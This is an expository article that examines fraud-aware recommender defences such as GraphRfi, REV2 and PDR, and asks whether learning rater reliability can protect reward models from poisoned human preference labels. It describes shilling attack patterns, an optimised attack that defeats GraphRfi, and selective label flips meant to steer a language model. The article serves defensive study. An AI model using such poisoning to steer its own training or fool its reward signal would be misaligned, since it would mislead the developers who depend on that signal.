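# Learning Rater Reliability Together with a Preference Model: Does the Defence Against Fake Ratings Work for Poisoned Human Feedback?

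## Fake ratings, preference labels and the question of transfer

Joint learning of rater reliability is a defence for systems that learn from people's judgements when some of those people may be careless or dishonest. The system learns to predict what each person will say and, in the same procedure, to estimate how reliable each person is. When its predictions for someone are badly wrong, it lowers its estimate of that person's reliability and gives their answers less weight in the next round of training. One version of the method protects online shops against fake product ratings. The same defence seems applicable to reward models, which score a language model's answers according to what people prefer, because they also learn from large numbers of human judgements, many of them from paid crowdworkers. Whether it works there depends on how much the two settings have in common.

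### Ratings and fake users

A recommender system guesses which products, films or posts a user will like. Collaborative filtering makes the guess from other users' behaviour: if two people have agreed about forty films, one person's opinion of a forty-first is evidence about the other's. Matrix factorisation, a standard way of doing this, gives every user u a short list of numbers p_u and every item i a list q_i of the same length, and predicts the rating as their product:

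r̂_ui = p_u · q_i

Suppose the lists have two entries, which happen to track action and romance. A user with (2, 0.5) and a film with (2, 1) give a predicted rating of 2 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 stars. In practice nobody chooses or names the entries. Training starts with arbitrary numbers and adjusts them to shrink the squared gap between actual and predicted ratings. When user u rates item i above the prediction, q_i moves a little in the direction of p_u, in proportion to the gap. That changes the predicted rating of item i for every other user v in proportion to p_u · p_v, so it rises most for users with similar tastes. This spillover makes collaborative filtering useful but also vulnerable, because a dishonest rating from an account with plausible tastes affects other users' predictions in the same way.

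A shilling attack inserts fake user profiles into a recommender system to promote or demote chosen items. The survey *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) distinguishes push attacks, which give the target item the highest possible rating, from nuke attacks, which give it the lowest. The usual motive is money. In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2018) describe a vendor who opens several accounts and uses each to rate the vendor's own product highly and competing products poorly. In *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection*, Zhang, Nguyen Hung and colleagues (2020) report that Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission accused Samsung of hiring students to post negative comments about HTC phones, and that Samsung faced a fine of 25 million Taiwanese dollars.

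A fake profile seldom stops at its target. An account that rated only the target would show no discernible taste, and Zhang and colleagues note that such an attack rarely shifts a recommender much. The attacker therefore adds ratings of filler items, which disguise the profile, and sometimes of selected items that resemble the target. The common patterns differ mainly in what the filler looks like:

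| Pattern | Filler items | Target item |
|---|---|---|
| Random attack | ratings drawn at random around the mean of all ratings | highest (push) or lowest (nuke) |
| Average attack | each item's own average rating | highest (push) or lowest (nuke) |
| Hate attack | highest rating on the scale | lowest (nuke only) |

The average attack disguises fake accounts better than the random attack does, because many honest users also rate close to each item's average. Yan and Van Roy describe an effective scheme that disguises them further. Each fake account rates the promoted products highly and everything else as an honest user would, so only a handful of its ratings are dishonest.

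The same paper contains an early argument that prediction errors can protect a recommender. It applies to algorithms whose predictions are equivalent to a mixture of two models, one learned only from honest data and one only from manipulated data. Each time the person receiving recommendations rates another product, the errors show which model describes that person better, and the manipulated model gets less weight in the mixture. If manipulators supply a fraction f of the data and the person has rated n products, the average distortion is at most (1/n) ln(1/(1 − f)). For example, a system that would predict 80% of like-or-dislike ratings correctly without manipulation can still get 75% right when a tenth of the data is manipulated, if each new user first rates at least 21 products. But the guarantee is an average over products, so it does not show how far the prediction for a single product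 can move, and attackers often target only one. It also relies on errors in predicting the honest recipient's ratings, whereas joint learning uses errors in predicting the suspected raters' own ratings.

### Preference labels and reward models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the technique into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels, each recording which of two responses a rater says is better, and train a reward model on them. Finally, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

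A reward model gives every response a single number. The developers behind *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training general-purpose reasoning models, built theirs from an existing language model of 72 billion parameters. They added a layer that outputs one score and trained the result on human pairwise choices with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

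Here r_a and r_b are the two scores. The chance that a rater prefers a is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when a leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. For each label, training lowers the loss −log σ(r_winner − r_loser), which shrinks as the winner's lead grows. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls this loss the default objective for reward models in human-feedback training.

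When response a is better and the model already scores it one point higher, an honest label widens the gap with a force (the slope of the loss) of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27. A reversed label narrows it with a force of 0.73, nearly three times as strong. The ratio of the two forces is e^(r_a − r_b), so a false label pulls harder the more the model favoured the better response. One such label among thousands changes little, but if raters consistently reverse a fifth of their labels, a true lead of two points settles at just under one, with response a still ahead. Because the reward model is a neural network that reads text, the scores of similar responses shift too, much as a fake rating affects similar users.

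Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, measured the effect by swapping labels at random in a public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers. The average gap between preferred and rejected responses fell by half once 16.3% of labels were wrong for a reward model of 86 million parameters, and 32.6% for one of 2 billion. Swapping 10% of labels lowered accuracy at picking the preferred response by only 0.9 of a percentage point. With 30% of labels swapped, errors on the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while errors on the most clear-cut pairs left it largely intact. This seems to conflict with the arithmetic above, in which false labels on clear cases have the largest effect, but that arithmetic covers only one step on one pair. Wu holds that close pairs contribute disproportionately to what a reward model learns over a whole dataset.

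The damage reaches the trained system because developers optimise that system against the reward model's scores. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the answer that each corrupted reward model scored highest, and graded the selections with a reward model trained on clean labels. When half the labels were swapped, they carried no information, and selection did no better than a random pick. The corrupted model's own scores still rose as the number of candidates grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen steady improvement. Because the grader is also a reward model, the experiment measures how far selection drifts from what clean labels would have produced, which is not quite the same as how far it drifts from what people would have liked.

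### Careless, random, opposed and selective raters

Random swapping makes for a clean experiment, but real raters go wrong in several ways, and a defence that works against one may be useless against another.

Careless raters are probably the most common case. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, list the usual causes among crowdworkers as too little knowledge of the subject, too little time or effort, and the wish to earn as much as possible per hour. Effort alone does not solve the problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of behavioural research to argue that people often answer without holding an opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Opinions formed on the spot are unstable but may still carry some signal.

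Raters who choose at random contribute no signal. Shejole and colleagues distinguish them from position-biased raters, who always pick, for example, the response on the left. If the interface shuffles the sides, both groups pick the better response about half the time.

Systematically opposed raters reverse the intended order. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024) calls people who deliberately answer wrongly adversaries, and people who answer at random without effort spammers. It describes colluding adversaries as a particularly hard case, since many methods assume that raters err independently of one another. An opposed rater still provides information. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a rater gives a coherent but reversed signal, which a system could recover by inverting it.

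Selectively corrupt raters label honestly almost everywhere but lie on chosen prompts or topics. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) studies a method of training on preference labels without a separate reward model. It contrasts accidental noise with attacks that flip a small, strategically chosen subset of pairs to steer a model towards a target behaviour. Selective raters are the bad raters most similar to the fake shopper with well-chosen filler items.

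### Down-weighting instead of deleting

Zhang and colleagues object to deleting everything a suspect supplied, because a detector tuned to catch most fraudsters will also catch genuine users, and losing their ratings can do more harm than good. A mistaken suspicion does less harm if it only lowers a rater weight, the factor by which one rater's data count in training. An honest user with a weight of 0.6 still contributes to training, and the weight can recover later.

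Preference data give further reason for caution. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. They interpret this as evidence that noise had been mistaken for opinion. They recommend excluding or down-weighting answers that carry no signal, and suggest weighting those that are only partly consistent. But when filtering changes nearly a fifth of the verdicts, a badly chosen cut-off could distort many of them.

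Deleting an opposed rater's labels also discards information the model could have learned from. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) assigns each comparison a number w between 0 and 1, and assumes that the reported label matches the true preference with probability w and is reversed with probability 1 − w. At w = 1 the label counts in full, at w = ½ it has no effect on the fit, and at w = 0 it counts in reverse. An ordinary rater weight instead multiplies the rater's share of the loss, so a weight of zero removes that rater's data.

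### Two testable claims

Joint learning estimates a rater's reliability at least partly from the residual, the difference between the rater's response and the one the current model predicts. Zhang and colleagues used this approach in GraphRfi, a recommender that trains a rating predictor and a fraud detector together. Their argument for the approach depends on two claims that can be tested separately.

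The first claim is that bad raters have larger residuals. Zhang and colleagues argue from cognitive psychology that a normal user behaves consistently and predictably, so ratings far from an accurate model's predictions point to a fraudster. For preference labels, consider an ideal case in which the reward model is correct and the better response leads by two points on every pair. An honest rater would choose the response the model scores higher on 88% of pairs, a random rater on 50%, an opposed rater on 12%, and a rater who lies on one prompt in twenty on 84%. Anyone who knows which raters are bad can check the claim by comparing the two groups' residuals. However, the argument depends heavily on the model being accurate, because a residual compares a rater with the current model, which has learned from all the raters, including the bad ones.

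Residuals also mean different things under the two formulas. Matrix factorisation includes p_u in the prediction, so a user with unusual but consistent tastes can still have small residuals. The plain Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the rater, though a modeller can add one for the chance of reversing a label or for the direction and strength of a rater's agreement with the scores. Without such a term, the formula predicts the same preference for everyone who sees a given pair, so a large residual reflects distance from the common ranking, which honest disagreement can cause as easily as malice.

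The second claim is that giving suspicious raters less weight improves the predictor, which then makes bad raters easier to identify. Zhang and colleagues write that the two components "mutually enhance each other". Testing this takes two measurements. The first is whether a predictor trained with the weights does better than one trained without them on honest data that neither has seen. The second is whether the residuals of good and bad raters lie further apart after the weighted round than before it. A gain on the first measurement does not guarantee a gain on the second. The loop can also make the predictor worse, because if the first predictor already fits the bad raters better than the honest ones, the same update takes weight away from the honest ones.

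## Training a fraud score and a rating predictor together

Before anyone built a fraud detector into a recommender's training, researchers tried to limit the damage from bad ratings by changing how the recommender treats large errors. Matrix factorisation uses a squared loss, so a rating four stars away from the prediction pulls on the model four times as hard as a rating one star away. M-estimators, which come from robust statistics, use a loss that grows more slowly than squared loss when the error is large. The best known, Huber's, squares errors up to a chosen threshold and grows linearly beyond it, which caps the pull of any single rating.

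Suppose four users give an item 2, 2, 3 and 5 stars, and the model has to fit these ratings with one number. Minimising squared error gives the mean, 3.0, while Huber's loss with a threshold of one star gives 2.67, because the 5 then has only as much influence as a 3.67 would.

Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl (2007), in *Robust collaborative filtering*, built a matrix factorisation on M-estimators and studied its stability under noise and spam. They concluded that M-estimators "do not add significant stability", although their algorithm could make better recommendations than existing recommenders. One likely reason is that the loss treats every rating separately. If a fake account has twenty well-chosen filler ratings, the model fits all twenty well, and the loss caps only the influence of the account's rating of the target item. The poor fit on that item does not reduce the influence of the account's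 other ratings. If enough fake accounts promote the same item, the prediction also moves towards their ratings until the errors are too small to be capped.

### Scoring users, items and ratings in turn

Kumar, Hooi and colleagues (2018), in *REV2*, attached the suspicion to the account. They rescale ratings to run from −1 to +1 and define three scores. The goodness G of an item is the rating a fair user would most likely give it, the reliability R of a rating runs from 0 to 1, and so does the fairness F of a user. In the simplest version of the method:

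G(item) = average of R × rating, over the item's ratings

R(rating) = ½ [F(user) + 1 − |rating − G(item)| / 2]

F(user) = average of R, over the user's ratings

Each score depends on the others, so the algorithm starts them all at 1 and recomputes them in turn until they stop changing. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with six users and three products, where five users agree with one another and the sixth contradicts them every time. The first product receives five ratings of +1 and one of −1, so its goodness drops to 4/6 = 0.67 in the first round. The dissenter's rating of it then has a reliability of ½ (1 + 1 − 1.67/2) = 0.58, against 0.92 for each of the others. Further rounds widen the difference:

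| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the five who agree | 1 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Fairness of the dissenter | 1 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Goodness of the first product | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

In this form, REV2 detects dissenters much better than it corrects product scores. The fairness scores separate quickly, but the product's score hardly recovers. The formula divides by the number of ratings, so lowering a rating's reliability moves the average towards zero, the middle of the scale. Dividing by the sum of the final reliabilities would give about 0.91.

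Kumar and colleagues prove that the procedure always converges. After t rounds, every fairness score is within (3/4)^t of its final value, or about 0.003 after twenty rounds. The proof doesn't depend on which users are honest, though. If the five agreeing users were a ring of fake accounts and the dissenter were the only honest customer, every number in the table would be the same.

The full version adds a default score for users with few ratings, and a behaviour score that penalises habits such as posting many ratings within minutes. The researchers tested these parts separately on a network of Bitcoin traders who rate one another's trustworthiness. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fraudster looks more suspect than a randomly chosen honest user (0.5 is guessing). A classifier trained on the fairness scores reached 0.71 with only the three equations above,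 which rely on disagreement with other raters. Adding the default score raised this to 0.81, adding the behaviour score instead raised it to 0.84, and adding both raised it to 0.88, so a good part of the performance came from information other than disagreement.

Fraud investigators at Flipkart, an Indian online marketplace, examined the 150 accounts that REV2 rated least fair and confirmed that 127 were fraudulent, including all of the first 80.

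REV2 compares every user's ratings with a single goodness score per item, so an honest customer with minority tastes gets a lower fairness score. The plain Bradley–Terry formula has the same problem with honest disagreement.

### How GraphRfi computes its fraud score

Zhang and colleagues replaced the shared goodness score with a prediction for each user, and the fixed update rules with a classifier trained on known fraudsters. The survey *Robust Recommender System* (2023) calls this type of defence in-processing detection, because it uses feedback from the recommender during training. The alternatives are to screen accounts before or after training.

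GraphRfi starts with statistics about each user's behaviour. These include the number of products rated, the spread of star ratings, the number of days between the first and last rating, the length of the username, the sentiment of the reviews, and how many readers voted those reviews helpful or unhelpful.

A graph convolutional network, a neural network that works on linked data, turns the user's statistics into a learned vector, using ratings as the links between users and items. For each item the user has rated, a small network combines the item's current vector with a vector for the number of stars. The model takes a weighted average of the results, with learned weights, and combines it with the user's own statistics. It builds each item's vector in the same way from the users who rated it. Another network predicts a rating from a user vector and an item vector.

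Next comes the step that makes this joint learning. For each user, the model averages the squared residuals over the n_u items that the user has rated:

error_u = (1/n_u) Σ_i (r_ui − r̂_ui)²

It appends this number to the user's vector and passes the result to the fraud detector. The residual is therefore one input among many, and the detector can learn to rely on it heavily or to ignore it. The residual also makes the model's fit look somewhat better than it is, because in the published equations a user's vector draws on all of that user's training ratings, including the one the model is predicting. A dishonest rating may have a small residual partly because it was already an input to the network.

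The detector is a neural random forest of five decision trees, each three levels deep. Each branch gives a probability that a user goes left, whereas an ordinary decision tree sends the user left or right by a fixed rule. The tree weights each leaf's prediction by the product of the probabilities along the path to it. If those probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the leaf's prediction has a weight of 0.36. The forest averages its five trees into a single probability g_u that user u is genuine. With these soft branches, a small change in any input makes a small change in g_u, so gradient descent can train the forest and the rating predictor together.

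Finally, g_u becomes the user's weight in the rating loss. Zhang and colleagues borrow the language of M-estimators and describe it as a bound on influence, but the same weight applies to all of the user's ratings.

### Why the rating loss cannot set the weights alone

The full training objective has two parts, with N ratings and M users:

L = L_rating + λ · L_fraudster

L_rating = (1/N) Σ g_u (r_ui − r̂_ui)², summed over all ratings

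L_fraudster = (1/M) Σ −log P(y_u), summed over all users with a known label

P(y_u) is the probability that the forest assigns to the user's known label. It equals g_u for a user labelled genuine and 1 − g_u for a user labelled fraudulent. The constant λ sets the weight given to the labels.

With only the first part of the loss, raising g_u multiplies a user's squared errors by a larger number, so it can never reduce the loss. The loss is minimised by setting g_u to zero for everyone. It is then zero whatever the predictor outputs, so the predictor has nothing to learn from. Anyone who writes a reliability-weighted loss will meet this problem, and it may not be obvious from a training curve, because the loss falls smoothly to zero.

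The labelled part makes distrust expensive. For a user labelled genuine, −log g_u grows without limit as g_u approaches zero. A short calculation shows how strong the protection is. For a genuine user with an average number of ratings, the terms of L that involve g_u directly are proportional to

g_u · error_u − λ log g_u

If training could set each weight freely, the loss would be lowest at g_u = λ / error_u, or at 1 if that ratio is above 1. Zhang and colleagues tried values of λ from 1 to 9 and got their best results at 5. With λ at 5, a user labelled genuine who has an average number of ratings keeps full weight until their mean squared error passes 5, when predictions typically miss by more than 2.2 stars. A user with four times as many ratings starts to lose weight at a mean squared error of only 1.25, because their errors count four times as often in the rating loss, while their label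 still counts only once.

For a user labelled fraudulent, both parts of the loss push the weight towards zero. For an unlabelled user, only the rating loss applies, and it also pushes the weight down. The forest limits this drop because it applies the same parameters to every user, so it can't lower the weights of unlabelled users without also misclassifying labelled users who resemble them.

Labels are one of several ways to stop a model from reducing its loss by distrusting users. REV2 needs no labels because it computes its weights as averages on a fixed scale and has no loss to reduce. A designer could also force the weights to average 1, but the model could then reduce its loss by shifting weight to the users it already fits best. Methods that treat reliability as a parameter of a probability model can also avoid the problem, because the likelihood includes a penalty for low reliability.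 GraphRfi relies on labels, so their quality is central to what follows.

### One round by hand

The four ratings from the start of the section show how the loop is supposed to work. With equal weights, the estimate for 2, 2, 3 and 5 is 3.0. The squared errors are 1, 1, 0 and 4, so the fourth user stands out. Suppose the detector, drawing on this error and on the fourth user's behaviour, assigns weights of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. The new estimate is

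(0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.2 × 5) / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2) = 7.3 / 2.9 ≈ 2.52

The fourth user's squared error grows from 4 to about 6.2, while the average for the other three falls from 0.67 to 0.26, which gives the detector a clearer signal. If the detector then cuts the fourth user's weight to 0.05, the estimate moves to 2.38 and that user's error rises to about 6.9. The limit is an estimate of 2.33 and an error of 7.1, reached when the fourth user is ignored entirely. The first round made nearly three quarters of the possible correction.

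This example favours the method more than a real recommender would, because all four users share one estimate. GraphRfi predicts a separate rating for each user, so it may learn to predict a 5 for the fourth. That user's error would then be small from the beginning and would give the detector little evidence of fraud. The loop is weaker when the model can fit each account more freely, as a flexible model can when accounts have few ratings.

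### Results on Yelp and Amazon

Zhang and colleagues tested GraphRfi on two collections of real reviews. The Yelp data hold 293,936 ratings by 32,393 users, and the Movies and TV data from Amazon hold 250,423 ratings by 12,630 users. In both, about 30% of the users carry a fraud label. For detection, the researchers trained on 80% of the labelled users and tested on the rest. They report F1, which combines the share of accusations that are correct (precision) with the share of fraudsters caught (recall):

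| Method | What it uses | Yelp | Movies and TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRfi | behaviour, rating graph, prediction error | 0.990 | 0.976 |
| OFD | autoencoder with a neural decision forest | 0.966 | 0.960 |
| DegreeSAD | popularity of the items each user rates | 0.921 | 0.633 |
| REV2 | fairness, goodness and reliability | 0.730 | 0.560 |
| FAP | suspicion spread along the rating graph | 0.026 | 0.338 |

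GraphRfi's lead over OFD on Yelp comes almost entirely from flagging fewer genuine users as fraudulent. The held-out fifth of the data contains roughly 6,480 users, about 1,940 of them labelled fraudulent. At the reported precision and recall, each method misses around 16 of the fraudulent users, but GraphRfi wrongly flags about 21 genuine users and OFD about 120. This is a useful improvement for a method that gives suspected users less weight.

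REV2's low score on Yelp deserves some caution. The method relies on each user's full record, and Kumar and colleagues had left a Yelp dataset out of their own experiments because it contained every review of some businesses but only some of each user's reviews.

Zhang and colleagues also simulated the standard attacks by rewriting the fraudsters' ratings to follow the random, average and hate patterns. GraphRfi's F1 stayed between 0.977 and 0.992 across both datasets. Its lead over OFD narrowed to 0.004 on Yelp under the random attack, where OFD already scored 0.986.

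For rating prediction, they set aside 20% of the genuine ratings as a test set. They trained each recommender first on the remaining genuine ratings alone, then with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and finally all of the fraudsters added. On Yelp, GraphRfi's improvement over matrix factorisation in root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical size of a miss, grew at each step:

| Share of fraudsters added | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
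|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement over matrix factorisation | 0.8% | 1.1% | 6.5% | 10.9% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The pattern of results is more persuasive than the final figure. On clean data, GraphRfi barely beat a far simpler method, so its later advantage must come mostly from handling the fraudsters.

The final figure overstates the method's advantage. Matrix factorisation was the best rival on Yelp when there were no fraudsters, but AutoRec, a neural recommender, overtook it once most of the fraudsters had been added. Two other recommenders built on graph networks, GraphRec and GCMC, generally did better than the remaining rivals and lost less accuracy under the simulated attacks, although neither has a fraud detector. Some of the 15.5% may therefore come from the graph network rather than the weights. On Movies and TV, the M-estimator method of Mehta, Hofmann and Nejdl, also a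 rival, beat the other four recommenders that use no graph network.

### What the fraud labels measure

Neither dataset contains fraud confirmed by investigators, as Flipkart's was. The Yelp dataset counts a user as a fraudster if Yelp's filter marked at least one of their reviews as fake. That filter is an algorithm, and a detector with an F1 of 0.990 has learned to reproduce its decisions, including any mistakes. If the filter relies on behaviour similar to the statistics in GraphRfi's input, matching its decisions almost perfectly is easier than detecting fraud that accurately.

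The Amazon labels have a more serious weakness. Zhang and colleagues took users with at least 20 votes from readers and labelled them genuine if more than 70% of the votes were "helpful" and fraudulent if fewer than 30% were. A genuine reviewer could fall below 30% by being rude about a popular film. The rule also leaves out everyone in between, who would be the hardest to classify. And the input statistics include each user's ratio of helpful to unhelpful votes, which is what defines the label. The paper describes no step that removes this ratio for the Amazon data. If it stayed in, a detector could score close to 1 by relying on it, and the residual could have added little. The scores in the first table would fit that explanation, since DegreeSAD, which uses only item popularity, scored 0.633 on Movies and TV compared with 0.921 on Yelp.

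The amount of labelling also matters. Training on 80% of the labelled Yelp users gives the detector about 7,800 examples of fraudsters, and few people who need a defence will have close to that many.

### Whether the loop itself helps

One could test the claim that the detector and the predictor strengthen each other by training GraphRfi once without the prediction error in the detector's input, and once with every user's weight fixed at 1. If each change hurts both tasks, the loop helps at least somewhat. Zhang and colleagues ran neither version. They tested the design's parts only by varying λ and the length of the learned vectors.

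The researchers attribute GraphRfi's lead over OFD to the prediction error, but GraphRfi also has a graph network and OFD does not. The test of vector length is mild evidence against this explanation. Longer vectors generally improved rating prediction but tended to make fraud detection worse, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. So a better predictor did not automatically produce a better detector, at least when the improvement came from a larger model.

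*A Comprehensive Survey on Graph Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2021) nevertheless repeats the claim that the two tasks benefit each other, with GraphRfi as its example. Other designs keep the user weights but not the full loop between the two tasks. *LoRec* (2024) protects recommenders that predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Purifier for Robust LLM-Empowered Recommendation* (2025), LoRec gives each user a weight but draws on a large language model's general knowledge to recognise fraudsters, including those who use unfamiliar attacks.

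Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2022) came closest to the missing experiment in *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection*. For one comparison, they attached a fraud detector to ordinary matrix factorisation and used the detector's output to weight users. The detector learned from the rating graph and fixed labels, and their description of it includes no prediction error. The detector could therefore influence the predictor through the weights, but the predictor's errors were never fed back to the detector.

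They then injected fake accounts that gave top marks to five chosen items, and labelled 30% of these accounts correctly as fake. In the attack shown here, the attacker trains a poisoned copy of the recommender to choose the filler items. The figures are the average share of users who found a promoted item among their top ten recommendations, so lower is better:

| Fake accounts, as a share of users | Yelp, no weights | Yelp, weights | Movies, no weights | Movies, weights |
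|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 21.4% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| 0.3% | 24.5% | 23.5% | 20.1% | 27.4% |
| 2.0% | 46.7% | 30.4% | 40.7% | 38.2% |

On Yelp, under the larger attack, the weights removed almost two thirds of the damage without using the residual. On Movies, they removed about a tenth of the damage under the larger attack and increased it under the smaller one. Weighting users by a fraud score can therefore protect a recommender, but not dependably, and the protection here did not depend on feeding the prediction error back. Nobody has measured what that feedback would have added. Lai and colleagues made the comparison in a paper whose main finding is that GraphRfi, even with its error feature, fails against an attack optimised to defeat it.

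## How the fraud score can end up protecting fake users

In GraphRfi, the rating loss pushes every user's weight towards zero, and the fraud labels counteract this for users labelled genuine. Lai and colleagues showed that the labels do the same for any fake account mislabelled as genuine. Training raises that account's weight until its ratings count about as much in the recommender as a genuine user's.

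### Fakes that start with a clean label

Lai and colleagues assume that a platform screens its accounts before training and catches some fraction of the newly injected fakes. The rest get the label "normal", like any other account that raised no alarm. Their analysis follows four types of user:

| Type | Who they are | Label | Fraud score during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | genuine users | normal | low |
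| II | fraudsters already in the dataset | fake | very high |
| III | injected fakes that the platform caught | fake | very high |
| IV | injected fakes that the platform missed | normal | keeps falling, towards the level of genuine users |

In most of their experiments, the platform catches 30% of the fake accounts. Their YelpCHI dataset covers 38,063 reviewers of Chicago restaurants and hotels, so an attack with 1% as many fake accounts adds about 380, and the platform misses about 266 of them. If the dataset's own labels are right, the only wrong labels are on those missed accounts, all of which the attacker controls. They make up fewer than 1% of all labels, an error rate that most fraud teams would be pleased with.

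The scores fall because of how GraphRfi trains its detector. For a user labelled genuine, the label penalty is −log g, where g is the user's weight. Suppose a fake user is mislabelled as genuine and the detector correctly gives it a low weight, g = 0.1. The penalty is then 2.3, compared with 0.1 at g = 0.9, so training pushes the weight up. The push is strongest when the weight is lowest, because the slope of the penalty has magnitude 1/g.

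Early in training, the detector's shared parameters limit the harm because missed fakes resemble the ones the platform caught. A pattern that separates the caught fakes from genuine users also raises the fraud scores of the missed ones. Later, a flexible detector can learn each missed fake as an exception to that pattern. Lai and colleagues saw the outputs of their replacement detector drift towards its starting labels in the same way, and thought overfitting was probably the cause.

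The rating predictor then makes the error harder to find. As a missed fake gains weight, the predictor fits its ratings more closely, which shrinks the residual that might have exposed it. Suppose an obscure product has three ratings: a 2 from an honest customer with no fraud label, and two 5s from missed fakes. With equal weights, the estimate is 4, and the squared error is 4 for the customer and 1 for each fake. If the detector responds by giving the customer a weight of 0.2 and each fake 0.9, the estimate rises to 4.7. The customer's squared error grows to 7.3, while each fake's falls to 0.09. The same feedback loop corrected the estimate in the earlier four-user example, but it amplifies its starting labels whether they are right or wrong, so it can worsen an estimate just as efficiently.

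### A worst-case attack

To measure how much damage this could do, Lai and colleagues built an attack called MetaC. The attacker knows all the data and the recommendation algorithm, and chooses the fake accounts' ratings to move five target products up as many users' lists as possible. Each account may give 15 ratings. A real attacker would rarely know this much, but a defence that works against MetaC doesn't depend on attackers lacking this knowledge.

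Zhang and colleagues had tested GraphRfi only against simple patterns such as the random and average attacks. The difference matters a good deal, as the results on undefended matrix factorisation show. The figures are the average share of users with a target product in their top fifty, when the attacker adds 1% as many fake accounts as there are users:

| Attack | YelpCHI | Movies |
|---|---|---|
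| None | 38.9% | 20.0% |
| Average | 67.3% | 39.9% |
| Random | 68.2% | 41.8% |
| Trial Attack, an earlier optimised attack | 71.7% | 50.7% |
| MetaC | 92.9% | 95.7% |

A designer who tested only the average attack on Movies would see a target product's reach double, but MetaC gets the product shown to nearly everyone with the same number of accounts. MetaC also did the most damage of the attacks Lai and colleagues tried on GraphRfi itself, again by the widest margin on Movies.

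The researchers fixed the detection rate at 30% instead of measuring how many of MetaC's accounts a real detector would catch. This assumption favours the attacker, because MetaC does nothing to make its accounts inconspicuous and the true rate could be higher.

### Labels as uncertain evidence

Lai and colleagues propose a repair, the Posterior-Detection Recommender (PDR), which treats each label as a prior, an initial probability that the evidence can change. A user labelled fake starts with a 99% probability of being fake, and a user labelled normal starts with 20%. A neural network then estimates a posterior, the probability that the user is fake given both the label and the rating data. The user's weight in the rating loss is one minus that posterior.

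Write s_u for the prior probability that user u is fake, q_u for the posterior, M for the number of users, and Q for the sum of all the posteriors, which is the number of fakes the model currently estimates. PDR replaces GraphRfi's label loss with

L_IP = Σ_u [ q_u log(Q / s_u) + (1 − q_u) log((M − Q) / (1 − s_u)) ]

Differentiating shows what this changes. Raising q_u alters the loss at the rate

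log(Q / (M − Q)) − log(s_u / (1 − s_u))

This compares the odds that a randomly chosen user is fake with the prior odds for user u. In YelpCHI, about a fifth of users are labelled fake, so the overall odds are about 0.25. The prior odds for a user labelled normal are 0.2/0.8, also 0.25. The two terms nearly cancel, so the loss barely penalizes the network for predicting that a particular user labelled normal is fake. The user's resemblance to known fakes can then determine the prediction. With GraphRfi's hard labels, the loss would penalize the same prediction heavily.

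The cancellation depends on the dataset, though. In Movies, about half the users are labelled fake, so the overall odds are close to 1 and the loss pushes everyone with a clean label strongly towards "genuine". Lai and colleagues used the same priors for both datasets, but anyone who copies PDR should choose priors to suit the expected share of fake users.

PDR also uses confident posteriors to revise the priors once the detector separates the labelled groups reasonably well on the training data. If a user's posterior is above 0.85, the prior moves 5% of the way towards it. If the posterior is below 0.4, the prior shrinks by 5% and the rule subtracts a further 5% of the probability that the user is genuine. Both thresholds become stricter as training continues.

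These two adjustments are very asymmetrical. If a missed fake has a posterior of 0.9, its prior rises from 0.20 to 0.235 in one update. If its posterior is 0.1, the prior drops to 0.145 and reaches zero after four updates. From then on, the loss very heavily penalises any suspicion of that account. So PDR can still lock in a mistake if a fake looks genuine when the revisions begin.

### How much the repair recovers

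Lai and colleagues also used MetaC to compare PDR with the hard-label detector for matrix factorisation described in the previous section. The injected accounts equal 1% of users, and the platform has caught 30% of them beforehand. The figures are the average share of users with a target product in their top ten:

| | YelpCHI | Movies |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 21.4% | 18.3% |
| Attack, no defence | 70.1% | 60.6% |
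| Attack, detector with hard labels | 33.9% | 56.3% |
| Attack, PDR | 30.9% | 53.9% |

On YelpCHI, hard labels removed 74% of the damage and PDR removed 80%. On Movies, the figures were 10% and 16%. Uncertain labels reduced exposure in both cases, but by only two or three percentage points, and on Movies more than half of users still saw a promoted product. As in the earlier comparison, hard labels also increased exposure in one case. When the attacker injected 0.7% on Movies, exposure was 45.6% with the hard-label detector and 42.4% with no defence.

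The ill-suited priors may help explain the weak result on Movies, but they can't fully account for it. Against the weaker attack from the previous section, also on Movies and with 1% injected, PDR cut exposure from 35.2% to 20.0%, close to the level without an attack, while hard labels cut it only to 28.2%. PDR's advantage over hard labels was largest against that attack.

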